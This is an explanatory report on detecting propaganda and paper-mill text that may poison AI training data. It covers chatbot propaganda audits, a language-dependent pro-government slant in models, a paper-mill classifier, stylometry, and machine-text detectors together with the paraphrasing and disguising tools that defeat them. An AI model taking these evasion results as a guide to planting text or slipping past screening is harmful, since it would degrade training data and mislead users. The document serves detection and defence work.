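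In this audit, the models also echoed the vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections had appeared early enough to be in their training data. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other reliable sources are also more likely to cover. Still, if the corrections did influence the models, a small number of accurate pages can protect a model on a subject that few people write about.

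Other audits count sources instead of false answers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions. These counts measure exposure to sources, not agreement with them. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 34 responses with Pravda links used them to support a false claim.

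Counting listed sites can also miss propaganda. *SWARM* (2026) is a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages, in which trained readers marked the pages that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known outlets missed most of those pages because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model found them more reliably, with an F1 score of 0.73 (a measure that combines the share of these pages it found with the share of its flags that were correct). Smaller models often mistook pages that only discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it.

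### The same question in Chinese and English

Most of these audits test specific false claims, but Waight and colleagues looked for a general pro-government slant by asking the same questions in different languages. A model draws more heavily on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese, so if state media had shaped that text, its answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The models were from 2023 and 2024 and presumably answered without web search, so retrieval is unlikely to explain any difference.

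In the first test, GPT-3.5 answered questions about political leaders, institutions and systems in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time for 191 questions about other subjects, close to the 50% expected by chance.

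Waight and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare more systems. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The difference was bigger for each company's larger model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

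Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask, so the team repeated the test with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again favoured China more in Chinese. In a wider sample of political requests from WildChat, half asked for text such as school essays and 30% for information or opinions. A slant could therefore spread through documents that users publish or hand in, as well as through the answers they read.

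### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Most text in such a language should come from that country, as with Turkmen and Turkmenistan, whereas Spanish text comes from many countries with different media systems. The researchers asked the same four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

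In countries with less media freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. Waight and colleagues state that this correlation cannot show that media control caused the slant.

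The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it is unlikely that some languages produce more positive answers about everything. It persisted when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the language of comparison, which makes something peculiar to English an unlikely explanation too.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. People may write favourably about their government out of patriotism or fear, without copying any official text. Censorship can produce the same slant by removing criticism, even if state media add nothing. A model might adjust its tone because the language of the prompt suggests that the user lives in the country. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much text they put online.

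A developer can also create language differences on purpose. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers about the war and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English, according to EU-funded research that its author described in the Kyiv Independent. This looks more like a company rule than an accident of training data. A deliberate rule is a less plausible explanation for the 37-country result, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to favour the governments of Turkmenistan and Tajikistan in those countries' languages.

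Evidence from outside the audit supports the explanation based on training data. Models trained further on scripted Chinese news became more favourable to China's government than those trained on similar unscripted news. State media also make up a large share of the web in some smaller languages. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media supply 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.0% of the Latin-script Serbian pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual training set. Almost all of the Serbian state media pages come from outlets under government control. The share is similar for Norwegian Nynorsk, at 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasters, so the volume of state media alone would not predict a slant.

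Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and probably unintentional. Governments shaped the news for their own citizens, and developers later trained models on what was freely available. A smaller study in the same paper suggests that public health agencies similarly affect models' answers about vaccine schedules. A detector designed to find hidden coordination would not flag a ministry or a state news agency that publishes under its own name, even though its text may influence a model more than a covert campaign.

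## Classifiers trained on known paper-mill products

A developer who has examples of planted text could train a classifier to find more of it. Researchers have already tried this approach on paper-mill products, for which retractions supply thousands of labelled examples. Scancar and colleagues built a classifier for cancer papers that caught most of the mill papers in two tests. However, the tests included few of the honest papers it was most likely to flag by mistake, and they did not measure how well it recognises papers from a new mill.

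### How the cancer-paper classifier works

The researchers took their examples from a database kept by Retraction Watch, a nonprofit that records retractions. They found 5,657 retracted papers tagged "Paper Mill" that were also in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Of these, 2,202 were cancer papers with usable text. They added the same number of presumably genuine papers as controls, used most of the 4,404 papers for training and tuning, and kept 551 for a first test.

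The classifier is a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each title and abstract into sentences. During training, every sentence from a mill paper counted as a mill sentence, even if any cancer researcher might have written it. To judge a new paper, the model gives each sentence a probability of coming from a mill and then averages them:

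*P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*,

where *k* is the number of sentences. It flags the paper if *P* is above a threshold, which the researchers chose to keep false alarms low. One very suspicious sentence among ten has little effect. If it scores 0.95 and the other nine score 0.2, the average is only 0.275. Ten sentences that each score 0.7 give an average of 0.7, so the method favours papers that are formulaic throughout.

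For a second test, the researchers used 3,094 suspect papers from lists compiled by image-integrity experts, who search published papers for manipulated figures. They also ran the classifier on 873 papers in which earlier researchers had found wrong genetic sequences or unreliable cell lines. Such errors can also occur in honest work, so they expected the classifier to flag most of these papers but not all.

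| Source of the suspect papers | Suspect papers flagged | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
| Image-integrity experts | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |
| Papers with wrong sequences or cell lines | 630 of 873 (72%) | No controls |

The matching 87% figures are encouraging because the two sets of labels rest on different evidence. The largest publisher also differs, with Wiley (mainly through Hindawi) publishing the most papers in the first set and Springer Nature the most in the second, so the classifier cannot simply have learned to recognize Hindawi papers.

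The 72% is harder to interpret. It is a useful independent check because the classifier had no information about the errors, but many of these papers report gene research, a field in which the classifier flags many papers anyway. The fairest comparison would be with error-free papers from the same field.

Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The classifier flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The share flagged was 36% for papers whose first author worked in China, 20% for Iran and 2% for the United States. The researchers stress that a flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of retracted mill papers.

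### Whether the controls could reveal a national bias

Most of the mill papers used in training came from Chinese institutions, so the classifier may have learned how Chinese scientists write English, or which subjects they study, instead of the features that distinguish mill papers.

The researchers chose their controls partly to reduce this risk. About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded mill retractions. Another third came from four elite journals: *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*. A further 600 were highly cited papers from Taiwan, where most people also speak Mandarin. Only 101 controls came from Chinese institutions, all published in the four elite journals. The researchers avoided ordinary Chinese papers because some might have been undetected mill products.

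Scancar and colleagues respond in two ways to the concern that the classifier is biased against Chinese authors. It wrongly flagged only 39 of the 3,375 controls in the two tests. Chinese papers also made up 90% of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of all the papers tested, whereas one might expect a classifier with this bias to flag too many Chinese papers.

The second point should compare the missed papers with the mill papers rather than with all the papers tested, because only a mill paper can count as a miss. The two tests contained 6,745 papers, of which 47%, or about 3,170, were Chinese. Few of the controls were Chinese, so nearly all of those 3,170 must be among the 3,370 mill papers, up to 94% of which were therefore Chinese. If the classifier missed Chinese and other mill papers equally often, roughly 90% of the papers it missed would be Chinese, which is what the researchers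 found.

The low number of false alarms doesn't rule out bias either, because the controls included almost none of the papers most at risk of being wrongly flagged, such as honest but unremarkable studies from provincial Chinese hospitals. The first test had about 13 Chinese controls, all from elite journals.

The false alarms may reflect a bias against Taiwanese and Chinese papers. They were five times as common in the first test as in the second. The main difference between the two sets of controls is that Taiwanese papers made up more than a quarter of the first, while the second came only from the Nordic countries and the four elite journals. If Nordic and elite-journal papers caused false alarms at the same rate in both tests, they account for about two of the 12 in the first. The other ten would then have come from about 88 Taiwanese and Chinese papers, a rate of roughly 12%. This estimate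 is rough, and Scancar and colleagues considered the false alarms too few to show any pattern.

A bias of that size would not overturn the main finding. The formula that corrects surveys of machine-written pages for detector errors also works here. If the classifier catches 87% of mill papers and wrongly flags 1% of genuine Chinese ones, mills produced about 40% of China's cancer papers. If it wrongly flags 12%, the estimate falls to 32%, and if it wrongly flags 30%, the estimate falls to 10%. Choosing between these estimates would require checking a broad sample of ordinary Chinese papers by hand, which Scancar and colleagues suggest as future work.

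The same objection came up when the team applied the classifier to 33,159 papers in 20 leading molecular oncology journals and flagged 4,085. Adam Day, whose London company Clear Skies sells a rival detector, said that false alarms might have affected the results, according to the Chinese news site ScienceNet (2026). Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, replied that the sample was large enough for the overall trends to hold. But a large sample reduces only random error, so it would not correct the results if the classifier consistently flagged one group of honest authors.

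The citation data from that study are a better defence. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers received 50–100% more citations than others in their first few years but had fewer readers. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so it could not have selected papers for this pattern directly. Differences between countries in what researchers read and cite might explain some of the pattern, but if mills sell citations, one would also expect little-read papers to be heavily cited.

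### Labels that depend on publishers

The classifier also depends on which papers publishers choose to retract. The "Paper Mill" tag records how Retraction Watch's staff interpreted a publisher's notice, and publishers investigate in different ways. *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina, 2026), a *BMJ* editorial about the study, adds that some journals may have little incentive to admit to large-scale contamination. A mill that places its papers mainly in those journals would have few papers in the training set.

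Labels also arrive late. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science journal index, put *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and removed it in May 2025. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, was still investigating suspected mill activity and other problems in October 2026, when it retracted 119 more papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Until a mill paper is retracted, a classifier trained on retractions can't use it as an example of mill output. If the paper is in the training set as presumed genuine, the classifier learns to treat similar papers as genuine.

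Day's own detector, Papermill Alarm, also depends on past cases. Day discussed stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, when introducing it. It returns an alert when a paper, in Day's words, "looks like past papermill-products". In 2022, Day ran the titles in PubMed through an early version and found that about 1% of the papers closely resembled mill products, according to Library Learning Space (2022). Silverchair has since announced that it will integrate the alarm into ScholarOne, a system for submitting papers to journals.

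Day reports that a later version found signals in 98.9% of the papers Hindawi had retracted over 12 months. This high sensitivity means little without a false-alarm rate, since a tool that flagged every paper would score 100%. In an interview with ROR (2023), a registry of research organisations, Day also pointed out that the institutions that trigger the alarm most often already have mill-related retractions. A detector designed to find papers like known mill products would tend to produce that result, so it is weak evidence that the alarm can find unknown mills.

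Publishers can tolerate some of these errors because people check the flagged papers. Three journals are testing the classifier by Scancar and colleagues, and their editors never reject a paper because of a flag alone. The journals do not tell authors about flags, and the researchers have not released the model, so that mills cannot adjust their templates to it. A developer could also keep a web classifier secret, but could not have people check every flagged page.

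### How the classifier handles new templates

Neither test measured how well the classifier recognises a new mill. The researchers split the Retraction Watch papers at random, so papers from one mill could appear in both the training set and the first test. The image experts' list is independent evidence of misconduct, but its papers cover many of the same subjects, such as microRNAs and lung cancer, and may come from the same mills. A proper test would exclude all of one mill's papers from training and then measure how many the classifier caught.

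Paper mills may also differ too much for one set of examples to cover them all. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* combined seven kinds of evidence, including odd phrases, formulaic structure, citations and co-authorship, and found distinct subtypes of paper mill. A classifier trained on the wording of one subtype could easily miss papers from another.

In the cancer study, the classifier's sensitivity varied with a paper's age. Papers from 2014 made up 3% of those tested but 12% of the misses, or about 52 misses among some 200 papers. Even if all 200 were mill papers, the classifier missed about a quarter of them, twice its average rate. The number of training examples peaked in 2022, so they probably included few of the templates that mills used in 2014.

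A similar problem may affect the newest papers. The number of flagged papers grew exponentially from 1999 to 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the decline: publishers and researchers may have pushed back successfully, mills may have adopted new templates after generative AI became available, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

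Slow listing is the easiest of these explanations to check. It would reduce the number of flagged papers, but not their share of all cancer papers unless PubMed lists mill papers more slowly than others. That share had passed 15% by the early 2020s. If it then fell along with the number, slow listing is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

It is harder to tell whether mills shrank or changed their templates. The mills must have lost some customers when Wiley closed 19 journals, but Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe organised scientific fraud as a fast-growing business involving networks of editors and authors. Newer templates certainly exist. Naddaf (2025), in *AI linked to explosion of low-quality biomedical research papers*, reported on hundreds of studies that seemed to follow one, each linking a complex health condition to a single variable in a public dataset. These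 studies differ from the gene and cell research that made up most of the classifier's training data. However, they are only indirect evidence about cancer mills, and independent researchers could also follow such a template.

Once publishers have retracted enough papers from 2023 and 2024, researchers could measure the classifier's sensitivity for those years. If it is still close to 87%, the number of mill papers probably did fall. If it is much lower, the classifier flagged fewer papers at least partly because it was out of date. A developer who screens web text faces the same ambiguity, because fewer alerts may mean that a campaign has stopped or that its writing has changed.

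### Labels and controls for web text

The closest web equivalent to a list of retractions is a list of sites that investigators have tied to an operation, such as VIGINUM's list of Pravda network sites or the Doppelgänger domains that the US Justice Department seized. These lists label whole sites, whereas a retraction applies to a single paper. The Pravda sites copy official notices as well as propaganda, and most of the Glassbridge press releases are advertisements. A classifier trained on every Glassbridge page might learn mainly to recognise press releases.

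Someone would therefore have to label individual pages, or at least remove the harmless ones. They would also need to remove duplicates before splitting the data into training and test sets. Otherwise copies of the same Pravda article could end up in both sets, and the classifier would score well by memorizing it.

Labels from investigations also reflect what investigators look for. Several of the best-documented networks are Russian, and much of their text is translated from Russian. If the control articles came from Reuters and the BBC, a classifier could separate the two groups by detecting clumsy translation. It would then flag an independent Russian newspaper's machine-translated English edition, much as a classifier trained against papers from *Cell* might flag a genuine study from China.

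Good controls would differ from the planted pages only in being honest. For the Pravda network, they could include machine translations of independent Russian and Ukrainian journalism, small local news sites with little editing, and articles about the same events from the same months. They should also include openly syndicated news, so the classifier doesn't treat all shared text as deceptive. People would have to check a sample by hand, since some supposedly independent sites could belong to undiscovered networks.

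Even with good controls, a classifier trained on one network would probably do worse on another than the cancer classifier did on the image experts' list. Cancer abstracts have much the same form, and many mills write about the same genes and diseases. Influence operations have less in common. The Pravda sites publish translated news, while the Hanover Institute publishes policy articles with questions as headlines. A model that had learned to recognise "BRIKS" and similar translation errors would find none of them in an article about Palestinian land.

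A classifier could instead look for the claims a campaign makes, which might make one trained on one network better at detecting another that pushes the same story. But it would have to distinguish pages that promote a claim from pages that report or debunk it, and the smaller models tested in *SWARM* often confused the two. It would also miss a campaign with a new message.

Before relying on such a classifier, developers could measure how much worse it performs on operations missing from its training data. They could train it on every documented operation except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each operation. They could also train it only on networks exposed before a certain date and test it on those exposed later. They should report the results separately for each operation, because a large network such as Pravda would dominate an average.

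Late labels are less of a problem for developers than for journal editors, because developers build new corpora partly from old crawls. Once a network is exposed, they can use its pages as examples to screen those crawls again before training the next model. The Pravda sites had been publishing for about a year when VIGINUM described them, though, and a model trained in the meantime could have learned from their pages.

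## Stylometry and detectors of machine-written text

The cancer-paper classifier had to be trained on thousands of known paper-mill papers. Stylometry can work without examples of the campaign itself. It compares a text either with the work of known writers or with what a language model would likely write.

### Function words and Burrows's Delta

Scholars trying to identify the author of an unsigned play often count function words such as "the", "of" and "but". These words occur in every text, and how often a writer uses them depends mostly on habit and little on the subject. In 2002, John Burrows turned such counts into a measure called Delta.

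The method takes the *n* most common words in a set of texts. For each word *i* and text *A*, it computes a z-score,

*z*ᵢ(*A*) = (*f*ᵢ(*A*) − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ(*A*) is the word's share of all the words in *A*, *μ*ᵢ is its average share across the texts, and *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of that share. Delta is the average difference between the z-scores of two texts:

Δ(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ(*A*) − *z*ᵢ(*B*)|.

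Suppose "the" makes up 6% of one text and 5% of another, and its average share is 5.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Its z-scores are 1 and −1, so it contributes a difference of 2. Dividing by the standard deviation stops the most frequent words from dominating the result. *More than Word Frequencies* (2012) defines Delta as the average of these differences across words. *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023) uses their sum, which ranks the candidates in the same order.

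*Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) explains that Delta is zero when two texts use the words equally often and has no upper limit. A single value therefore means little, so scholars compute Delta between the unsigned text and each candidate's work. The lowest value points to the most likely author. In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) tested a variant that did at least as well as the original, and they showed how much each word adds to the distance.

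One candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text, and a developer who screens web pages has no list of candidates. Grouping texts by style, as the study of Tirso de Molina does, is closer to what the developer needs. But language models weaken the link between a style and a person, because one operator can produce many styles and thousands of strangers who use the same chatbot can produce text in much the same style.

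Simple style features add only a little to detectors' ability to tell machine from human writing. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, combined three detectors and searched for the weights that worked best. These were about 55% for a trained neural classifier, 30% for a method that uses a model's probabilities, and 15% for five style features, including vocabulary variety and variation in sentence length.

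### How well a model predicts a text

A language model assigns a probability to every token, given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability, called surprisal, is low for a predictable token and high for an unexpected one. The average over a text of *N* tokens is

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. If a model gave each token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity is a sign of machine writing. Contracts and simple school essays also have low perplexity, however, and a machine-written story about a lobster who practises tax law may have a high one because its subject is so odd.

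Binoculars, a detector from 2024, tries to correct for this with a second model. *VietBinoculars* (2025) describes the pair as closely related models that divide text into the same tokens. The score is a ratio:

*B*(*x*) = *L*₁(*x*) / *X*₁₂(*x*), with *X*₁₂(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*₁(*v*) log *p*₂(*v*).

Binoculars flags texts with a low ratio between two average surprisals. The numerator is the first model's average surprisal for the actual text. The denominator is the average surprisal the second model would have if each next token came from the first model's predictions. An unusual subject raises both numbers. If the numerator is 2.4 and the denominator is 3.0, the ratio is 0.8. A person's text on the same subject might have a surprisal of 3.3, which gives a ratio of 1.1 with the same denominator.

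Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, used a related score, the actual surprisal minus the expected surprisal. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5. With GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, as the scorer, the method reached 0.82 on text from GPT-4-Turbo and 0.88 on text from GPT-4o.

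They also tried ignoring the half of each text where the next token was easiest to predict. This raised the average from 0.85 to 0.93 on text from five older, smaller models but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.79 on GPT-4-Turbo. Improving a detector by testing it on small models may therefore make it worse at detecting text from the models people use.

Detection results on newer models vary with the subject of the text. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on the least predictable 15% of tokens. It scored 0.94 on scientific text from GPT-5, compared with 0.73 for plain surprisal, but no method reached 0.80 on financial text. The new detector's score fell to 0.78 after GPT-5 paraphrased its own scientific text. Each dataset had only 150 human-written examples.

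### New models, short texts and translations

A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that screening requires. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested this with 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. They used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version reduced every abstract to its key points and wrote a new one from them. The researchers then set each detector to flag 1% of the human abstracts. At that setting, Binoculars and three other public detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version.

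Detectors that the researchers trained themselves did much better when the training data included the model that wrote the test text. When the training and test rewrites came from the same version, the median detector caught 99.9% of them. A more realistic test used only the same company's earlier versions for training. The detectors then caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23. Detectors trained on newer models could also fail on older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. This matters for pretraining because a crawl contains text from models released over many years.

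Covering all the versions at once did not fully solve the problem. Flagging any text that at least one of the 23 detectors caught meant flagging 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed 33.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. The commercial detector Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

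Articles that a model writes from scratch may be easier to catch than these rewrites. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash either polish published abstracts or write new ones from the articles. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the new abstracts, but 36% of the polished versions of older abstracts and 20% of the polished versions of recent ones. After the researchers ran all the machine-made versions through commercial software for disguising AI text, Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, each caught fewer than 5%.

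Detectors do worse on short and non-English texts. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors on text in eight languages. Binoculars had an F1 score of 76% at its best threshold and 60% with false alarms limited to 1%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that gave every text the same label would score 33% on this version of F1. Scores for the shortest texts, 64 tokens long, were typically 45–55% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese and 55–65% in the other languages. They rose to 65–73% for longer texts, and the gap between languages narrowed.

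The best detectors in that comparison were neural classifiers trained on the benchmark's own data. One of them, mDeBERTa, scored 98% on languages missing from its training data, but 76% on them when it also had to recognise human text that a model had polished. More training data in other languages would help, and *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) supplies about 340,000 Russian examples, some of them from Russian models.

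Wu and colleagues also translated texts into another language and back. This lowered scores the least of the eight alterations they tried, to an average of 58%, compared with 39% for the most harmful form of paraphrasing. But the Pravda network mostly translates human-written propaganda once, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Karr and colleagues tested. A detector might react to the translation software's word choices or to the human author's argument and structure, so good results on machine-written articles do not show that it would catch Pravda pages.

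### False alarms on human writing

People who write in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which make their text predictable to a language model. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English exam essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as machine-written, though the seven rarely flagged texts by native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words (*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 2026), but many web pages are that short.

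A much larger test found that the problem depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company, where one of the researchers works. A detector that used plain surprisal flagged 99.8% of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT, as machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares actual with expected surprisal, flagged 25.2%, and Binoculars flagged 0.0%. Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 31.6% but lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

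The test had no comparison group of native speakers, so it does not show how much of this comes from non-native style. Binoculars' result also does not show that it is a good detector, because humans wrote all the manuscripts and a detector that flags almost nothing will do well on such a test. On the PNAS abstracts, Binoculars missed most of the machine-written text even at a more permissive setting that allowed 1% false alarms.

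Commercial detectors now seem to make few mistakes on text written without a model. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But Pangram flagged 64% of the same abstracts after Gemini had polished them, although the research and the argument were still the authors' own. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports few false alarms when only Pangram's "AI" label counts as a detection, but many more when the "mixed" label counts too. A developer who removed everything with traces of a model would lose many pages written in good faith, especially by people who use a model to correct their English.

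### Estimating the share in a collection

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is machine-written without judging any single document. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) did this by looking for words that had suddenly become common. They counted the words in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts and projected each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that language models had processed at least 4.5% of that year's abstracts.

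Combining 222 rarer style words raised this minimum to 11%, and a separate group of ten common words gave the same figure. The new words that spread during the Covid pandemic were mostly subject words such as "remdesivir", while almost all the excess words of 2024 were style words.

The estimate is a minimum because some machine-written abstracts contain none of the chosen words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened it. The formula that corrects surveys for detector errors applies here too, with a word in place of the detector. If *q* is the share of all texts containing the word, *h* the share of human texts containing it and *m* the share of model-assisted texts containing it, the share that a model helped to write is

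*β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Nobody knows *m*, but it cannot exceed 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, which gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The researchers then used sets of words so large that nearly every model-assisted text should contain at least one of them. This brings *m* close to 1 and the minimum close to the true share. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from that month showed signs of a model's help. A full paper counts even if a model edited only one part of it.

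The method relies on knowing how people would have written without chatbots. That becomes harder each year, since people may pick up words that chatbots use often or start to avoid them. A new website has no older pages to supply a trend, so an investigator would have to use older pages from similar sites.

Liang and colleagues also developed a mixture estimate, which uses samples of both human and machine text as references. For each document *x*ⱼ, let *P*(*x*ⱼ) be its probability if a person wrote it and *Q*(*x*ⱼ) its probability if a model did. The one unknown is the machine-written share *α*, and the estimate is the value that makes the observed collection most likely:

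ℒ(*α*) = Πⱼ [(1 − *α*)*P*(*x*ⱼ) + *αQ*(*x*ⱼ)].

Suppose the references show that 10% of human pages and 60% of machine pages contain the word "crucial", and that 25 of 100 new pages contain it. If that word is the only evidence, the likelihood is

ℒ(*α*) = (0.1 + 0.5*α*)²⁵ (0.9 − 0.5*α*)⁷⁵.

This is highest when 0.1 + 0.5*α* equals the observed 0.25, so *α* is 30%. The minimum from the previous method would be 0.15/0.9, or about 17%. Even if *α* is 30%, a page with the word has a 72% chance of being machine-written and a page without it has a 16% chance, so we can't tell from the estimate who wrote either page. With only 100 pages, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. With 10,000 pages, it would be less than two.

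More pages would not correct a bad reference sample. If the unknown writers used a model or prompt that produces "crucial" in only 40% of pages, the true share would be 50%, not 30%. Holzwarth and colleagues point to a real case of this kind, in which two studies used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated 35% and 18%.

### SynthSentry

Academic estimates of this sort measure how people write papers, whereas *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a score for deciding whether a body of text is safe to train on. The score requires a sample of clean text from before generative AI became common, but no labelled machine text or access to the model that wrote it. It measures three features of each document.

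The first measure is lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The second is how quickly the frequencies of short word sequences fall from the most common to the rarest, since machine text tends to contain fewer rare sequences. For the third, three small language models (distilgpt2, pythia-70m and opt-125m) each compute the average surprisal of the document's first 256 tokens, and the score uses the variance among their results. Other researchers had found that models' results vary less on machine text than on human text.

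The method averages each feature over a corpus, leaving out extreme documents, and combines the three averages in a Mahalanobis distance:

*s* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)].

Here *f* lists the corpus's three features, *μ* lists their averages in clean text, and the matrix *Σ* records how much each feature varies in clean text and how the features vary together. If the features were uncorrelated, *s* would be the square root of the sum of their squared z-scores. Two features that were each two standard deviations above average would then give a distance of 2.8. If those two features usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.8, the same result would be less surprising, so the distance would be only 2.1.

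In the first test, the combined Mahalanobis score did no better than lexical diversity alone. The researchers made 36 small corpora by mixing a few clean sentences with repetitive templates in different proportions, then checked whether the score ranked the corpora correctly. Its rank correlation with the true proportion was 0.93, compared with 0.97 for lexical diversity. Repetitive templates are easy to recognise by their vocabulary, so this result is weak evidence of how the score would perform on fluent text.

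The second test used text from four small generators. For each generator, the researchers computed the score with all three scoring models and again without any scoring model from the generator's family.

| Generator | AUROC, all scoring models | AUROC, own family left out |
|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| pythia-70m | 0.972 | 0.892 |
| opt-125m | 0.927 | 0.958 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 0.934 | 0.934 (no model to leave out) |

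Each comparison used 12 clean and 12 generated documents, and repeated runs differed by 0.05 to 0.15, so the differences between the columns may be due to chance. All four generators are also far smaller and weaker than the models a campaign could use. Han and colleagues' results show that a method that works on weak models may not work on strong ones.

The third test measured false alarms in six kinds of text, using two thresholds. The naive threshold came from the same 15 documents that supplied the averages. The bootstrapped threshold came from repeatedly resampling a separate pool of 100 clean documents.

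| Kind of text | Naive, 5% intended | Bootstrap, 5% intended | Naive, 1% intended | Bootstrap, 1% intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web prose | 10.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| News | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Encyclopedic | 21.1% | 4.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Legal contracts | 21.1% | 4.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Clinical notes | 21.1% | 4.4% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.1% |

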